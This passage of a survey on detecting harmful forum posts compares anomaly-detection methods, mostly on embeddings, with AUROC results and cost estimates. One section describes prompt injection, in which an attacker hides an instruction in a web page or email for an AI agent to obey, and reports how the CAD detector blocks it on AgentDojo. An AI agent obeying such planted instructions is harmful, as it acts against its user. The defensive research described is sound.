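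*Learning with Few* (Maia and Costa, 2025) more directly compares eight detectors that use no labels with four methods that do, using vectors from six frozen encoders. Its six datasets, three in Portuguese and three in English, cover news topics, sentiment and hate speech, and anomalies make up 5% of each. The methods with labels had a higher median AUROC on every dataset, and the best of them often passed 0.90. The gains were larger for sentiment and hate speech than for news topics, which fits the earlier diagnosis that the vectors often hold information that a detector cannot pick out without labels. Switching between multilingual and Portuguese encoders made no significant difference.

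However, the main comparison used more labels than "few" suggests. Every anomaly in the training data had a label and everything else counted as normal, which is close to ordinary classification with one rare class. A plain neural network classifier was competitive with the specialised methods, so most of the gain probably came from the labels and not from how the methods used them.

Maia and Costa also varied the number of labels on the three Portuguese datasets, using DevNet, an earlier deviation-learning method. They started with 10 labelled anomalies and added more until these made up 5% of the training data. On tweets labelled for sentiment, DevNet came close to its best performance with labelled anomalies making up less than 1% of the training data. On hate speech, it improved slowly, varied a lot between random draws, and had not clearly levelled off at 5%. That dataset has about 11,700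 harmless posts, so 5% is roughly 600 hateful ones, before setting any aside for testing. A moderator with a few hundred labelled posts could expect some improvement but not a stable detector.

Soustas and Edwards (2026) report in *Textual anomaly detection* that embedding quality matters most, but that FATE is essential for fast-changing subjects such as politics and sport. This is plausible because harmless posts on those subjects are often new too, and labels can teach a detector not to flag posts just because they are new. They present their study as an evaluation of unsupervised methods, but FATE uses labels, which gives it an advantage over methods that have none.

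Labels for known harm may not help with new harm. *Explainable Deep Few-shot Anomaly Detection with Deviation Networks* (2021) notes that the labelled anomalies and those that appear later may belong to different classes and have entirely different features. A network trained on 50 racist posts won't necessarily give an investment scam a high score. *Anomaly Detection in Human Language via Meta-Learning* proposes training a system on several detection tasks so that it learns to adapt to a new kind of anomaly from a handful of examples, though someone must still find and label those examples.

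### Several encoders at once

A moderator without labels cannot tell which encoder suits the forum. Liu and colleagues' method, MCA2, uses several encoders together. It passes each encoder's vectors through a separate autoencoder and uses the reconstruction error as one part of the anomaly score.

A contrastive part compares the codes, the compressed vectors inside the autoencoders. Let *z*ᵢ and *z*′ᵢ be the codes of text *i* from two encoders. Their match is

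*p*ᵢ = exp(cos(*z*ᵢ, *z*′ᵢ)/*t*) / Σ [exp(cos(*z*ᵢ, *z*′ₘ)/*t*) + exp(cos(*z*ᵢ, *z*ₘ)/*t*)],

where the sum runs over the other texts *m* in the batch and *t* is a constant. Training raises *p*ᵢ for normal texts, so the two codes of an ordinary post come to resemble each other more than they resemble the codes of other posts. A strange post may break this pattern, and −log *p*ᵢ then rises. The final score is a weighted sum of the reconstruction and contrastive scores, and a small network sets each encoder's weight for each text.

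The contrastive part does most of the work. Without it, the AUROC on OLID's offensive tweets fell from 0.64 to 0.52, while removing the reconstruction part or the weights hardly changed it. Liu and colleagues tried MCA2 with three OpenAI encoders and with a mixture of OpenAI's large encoder, BERT, Qwen and Llama. All of these AUROCs come from clean training:

| Dataset | LUNAR, OpenAI large | FATE | MCA2, three OpenAI encoders | MCA2, mixed encoders |
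|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email spam | 0.98 | 0.78 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| SMS spam | 0.72 | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| COVID fake news | 0.97 | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| LIAR2 | 0.77 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Hate speech | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.56 |
| OLID | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.49 |

On hate speech, 0.74 is well above the 0.64 that Cao and colleagues got from the best of their 64 combinations. LUNAR reaches 0.72 with one encoder, so using several explains little of the difference. The rest comes from either the clean training data or LUNAR itself, which Cao and colleagues did not test. At 0.74, under the bell-curve assumption, catching half of the 3,000 harmful posts in our forum's week would mean flagging about 17,600 harmless ones, which is better than 29,700 but still far too many.

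Using more varied encoders did not help detect abuse. The mixed version scored 0.17 lower on hate speech and fell below chance on OLID, although OLID is too small to conclude much from the second result. If every encoder places a hateful post about football among the other football posts, comparing the encoders will not show that the post is unusual.

Liu and colleagues also searched for the best settings separately for each dataset, from over a million possible combinations. Choosing well among them requires labelled harmful texts, which the method is meant to work without. The researchers acknowledge that running several encoders on every post also adds computation and delay.

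### Scoring each word

Because averaging weakens the signal from short insults, two methods from September 2026, SIM and DiFA, score every word separately and then combine the scores. They can also show a moderator which word triggered the detection.

SIM, by Yan and colleagues, splits BERT's vector for each word into blocks. An attention mechanism lets the blocks exchange information, so a deviation in only a few of the 768 dimensions isn't necessarily lost in the total. The training data contains no anomalies, so SIM creates artificial ones. It moves a normal word's vector away from its neighbours, then rescales it to its original distance from the centre of the batch. The new vector is at a normal distance from the centre but corresponds to no real word. The network is trained with the deviation penalty to separate these artificial vectors from real ones, and a post's score is that of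 its most anomalous word.

DiFA, by Qian and colleagues, gives each word two scores. The first measures how far a word's combination of 16 features, such as its share of digits, repeated characters and similarity to the neighbouring words, departs from that of normal words. The second uses two decoders, a "teacher" trained to rebuild the vectors of normal words and a smaller "student" trained to imitate the teacher. A word scores high if the teacher rebuilds its vector badly or the student's output differs from the teacher's. To make the two scores comparable, DiFA converts each to a measure of rarity. If 9 of 9,999 normal words score at least as high as the new word, its rarity value is −log(10/10,000), or 6.9.

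Both teams tested on text messages, customer reviews and sentences with grammatical errors. For whole text messages, SIM had an AUROC of 0.89 and DiFA 0.91, compared with about 0.6 for TokenCore, an earlier method that measures each word's distance to normal words. Qian and colleagues also tried simpler ways to combine DiFA's word scores. On the text messages, the mean gave 0.80 and the maximum 0.89, as we would expect if averaging hides short signals. On grammatical errors, the mean did better, with 0.76 compared with 0.71 for the maximum.

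These results provide little evidence about harm so far. The "spam" anomalies are strings of gibberish, such as "Kjjjjggjgjytfd", inside otherwise normal messages. Real spam consists mostly of real words, and neither team tested slurs or links.

Word-level scoring is worth trying for links and slurs. A link has an unusual mix of letters, digits and punctuation, which DiFA measures directly. A slur should lie far from the words of a clean normal background, however friendly the rest of the message is. But no word in "You people ruin every thread" is unusual, so scoring words separately offers little help there. Dialect spellings, Welsh place names and typing errors are also unusual, so these methods could worsen false alarms on minority writers.

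Taking the maximum also penalises long posts. Suppose 1% of normal words score above the threshold, independently of one another. A ten-word post then has a 10% chance of a false alarm, and a 200-word post has an 87% chance. DiFA reduces this risk by blending four ways of combining the scores and accounting for post length.

### The surrounding conversation

A detector that receives only the text cannot separate mocking uses of "Nice one, genius" from friendly ones. *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text* (Liu, Ma and Vorobeychik, August 2026) suggests a way to add the missing context without retraining the encoder. Its method detects a different kind of harm, *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides an instruction in a web page or email, hoping an AI agent will obey it. "Send the payment to this account" may be part of the user's own errand or an attack,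 depending on what the user asked for.

Their detector, CAD, uses a frozen encoder φ with 1,024 dimensions and represents each sentence by two vectors side by side:

φ(sentence) and φ(request + document) − φ(request + document without the sentence).

The second vector measures how much the sentence changes the embedding of the surrounding text. A small neural network, trained on labelled sentences, then classifies the pair of vectors. The method is supervised and does not use a background of normal text.

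Without a defence, a standard attack succeeded in 60% of cases on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office and banking tasks for AI agents. With CAD, it never succeeded, and attacks adapted to the defence succeeded in 8% of cases. CAD also reduced the share of legitimate tasks the agent completed from 66% to 58%, because it removes some harmless sentences. On AgentDyn, a harder set of tasks, removing the rest of the document from CAD's input cut the share of completed tasks from 37% to 17%. The context mainly helped CAD keep harmless sentences.

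On a forum, the reply could take the place of the sentence and the thread that of the document. Two identical replies in different threads would then get different vectors, which removes the hard limit on detectors that see only the words. Whether the difference would be useful is another matter. Imagine an encoder that only averages fixed word vectors. If a reply supplies a share *r* of the words, with average *u*, and the rest of the thread has average *v*, the second vector is

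*ru* + (1 − *r*)*v* − *v* = *r*(*u* − *v*).

For a five-word reply in a thread of 200 words, *r* is 0.025, so the vector only faintly reflects how the reply's content differs from the thread's. A real encoder mixes information between words and may capture more, but much of the difference could still be topic. An anomaly detector on these vectors might therefore flag off-topic replies before mockery. A trained classifier could learn to ignore changes of topic, but giving classifiers the parent comment has had mixed results, which is a reason not to expect too much.

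### A written policy

None of these methods has an obvious place for a forum's rules, but a language model's prompt can include a definition of harm, a few labelled examples and the post to judge. Zhang and colleagues compared three open language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with a BERT classifier trained separately for each task. The language models' best F1 scores were 0.971 on toxicity, against 0.969 for BERT, and 0.994 on SMS spam, against 0.985 for BERT. They reached these scores with prompts that contained 64 or 128 labelled examples and no written definitions.

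Definitions helped more when the model had to judge toxicity, spam and negative sentiment together. With 192 examples in the prompt, adding definitions raised Llama's F1 from 0.918 to 0.934, mostly by reducing false alarms. Zhang and colleagues also simulated a user who doesn't mind toxic comments. When the prompt defined such comments as benign and included eight matching examples, the model let about 99% of them through and still caught spam and negative reviews as well as before. With one or two examples and no new definition, the 128 examples of other harms tended to outweigh the user's request.

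OpenAI's open gpt-oss-safeguard models, released in October 2025 with roughly 20 and 120 billion parameters, reason about whether a text breaks a policy that the user supplies. A forum can therefore change a rule by editing a sentence of the policy, whereas a BERT classifier would need new labels and more training. But Zhang, Peng and Loftin found that a model may not follow a rule it is given.

Llama flagged 20% of harmless Mastodon posts when its examples came from public datasets. Examples from Mastodon did not help until Zhang and colleagues added a short reason for each label, written by another language model. Llama then flagged 1.9% of the harmless posts and still caught 80% of the harmful ones. At those rates, it would correctly flag about 2,400 of our forum's 100,000 posts and wrongly flag about 1,840, a precision of 57%. The detector with an AUROC of 0.82 had a precision of 13%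 and caught half of the harmful posts.

The comparison is rough. The definition of harm on Mastodon included gloomy posts, and 40% of the test posts were harmful. Llama had flagged half of the test posts in an earlier pass, so the test contains more harmless posts that are hard to classify than a normal feed does. The false alarm rate in a normal feed could well be lower.

A language model with 8 billion parameters does about 350 times as much computation per token as the compact encoder all-MiniLM-L6-v2. If each post has 30 tokens, a graphics processor that sustains 10¹⁴ operations a second could embed the week's posts with MiniLM in a second or two. The language model would take about 8 minutes if it processed its instructions once and reused them, or about 9 hours if it processed 2,000 tokens of instructions and examples again for every post. These rough figures suggest that a forum of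 this size could run a language model on every post. A platform with hundreds of millions of posts a day would have a much stronger reason to use a compact encoder, particularly if it has enough labels to train a classifier on the vectors.

### Looking inside a language model

A language model also produces its own vectors as it processes text. LatentBiopsy, the detector in *The Geometry of Harmful Intent* (2026), takes them from the *residual stream*, the running vector that each layer of the model updates. It learns the usual angle of this vector from only 200 safe prompts, then gives a new prompt a high score if its angle is unusually large or small. Checking both extremes matters because harmful prompts had the largest angles in one of the two small Qwen models tested and the smallest in the other.

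The AUROC for separating harmful prompts from ordinary ones was at least 0.937 in all six versions of the models, including "abliterated" versions, which lack the mechanism for refusing harmful requests. The detector also perfectly separated harmful prompts from harmless ones with aggressive wording. This suggests that anomaly detection can use a language model's internal vectors to identify harmful intent without any harmful examples.

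A perfect score could also come from a simpler difference between the two sets of prompts, such as length, format or subject, so this should be checked. The models have only 0.5 and 0.8 billion parameters, and the task is to recognise dangerous requests to a chatbot. Somebody who asks how to make a weapon states a harmful aim fairly openly, unlike somebody who replies sarcastically on a forum. Running LatentBiopsy on the hate speech and OLID tweets would be an easy way to test whether the result carries over.

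### Which of these are still anomaly detection?

An anomaly detector gets its idea of harm from ordinary text. By that standard, only some of these methods qualify:

| Method | Does it model ordinary text? | Where does its idea of harm come from? |
|---|---|---|
| MCA2 | Yes | Departure from normal text, with settings tuned for each dataset |
| SIM and DiFA | Yes | Departure from normal words, plus artificial anomalies |
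| LatentBiopsy | Yes | Departure from 200 safe prompts |
| FATE and DevNet | Yes | Labelled anomalies |
| CAD | No | Labelled sentences |
| Language model with a policy | No | A definition, usually with labelled examples |

The artificial anomalies in SIM and DiFA are a mild form of supervision because the designers decide what an anomaly should look like, even though nobody labels harmful texts. DiFA trains partly on mutated strings, which helps explain why it finds gibberish.

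FATE and DevNet are harder to categorize. The ordinary posts still shape much of the score when there are ten labels, but when every anomaly is labeled, as in the main comparison by Maia and Costa, little distinguishes the two methods from a classifier.

MCA2 would probably flag the first posts about the earthquake. A language model with a policy has no reason to flag them, because asking whether relatives are safe breaks no rule. But MCA2 may do better on a new scam, which it could flag for being unusual, while a model whose policy lists last year's scams might let it through.

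A forum could combine the two by having the language model check whatever the detector flags. That would clear most of the earthquake posts and might still catch the new scam. But if the detector can't distinguish a hateful post about football from ordinary football talk, the post would never reach the language model. For hate speech, the forum would do better to run the language model on every post.
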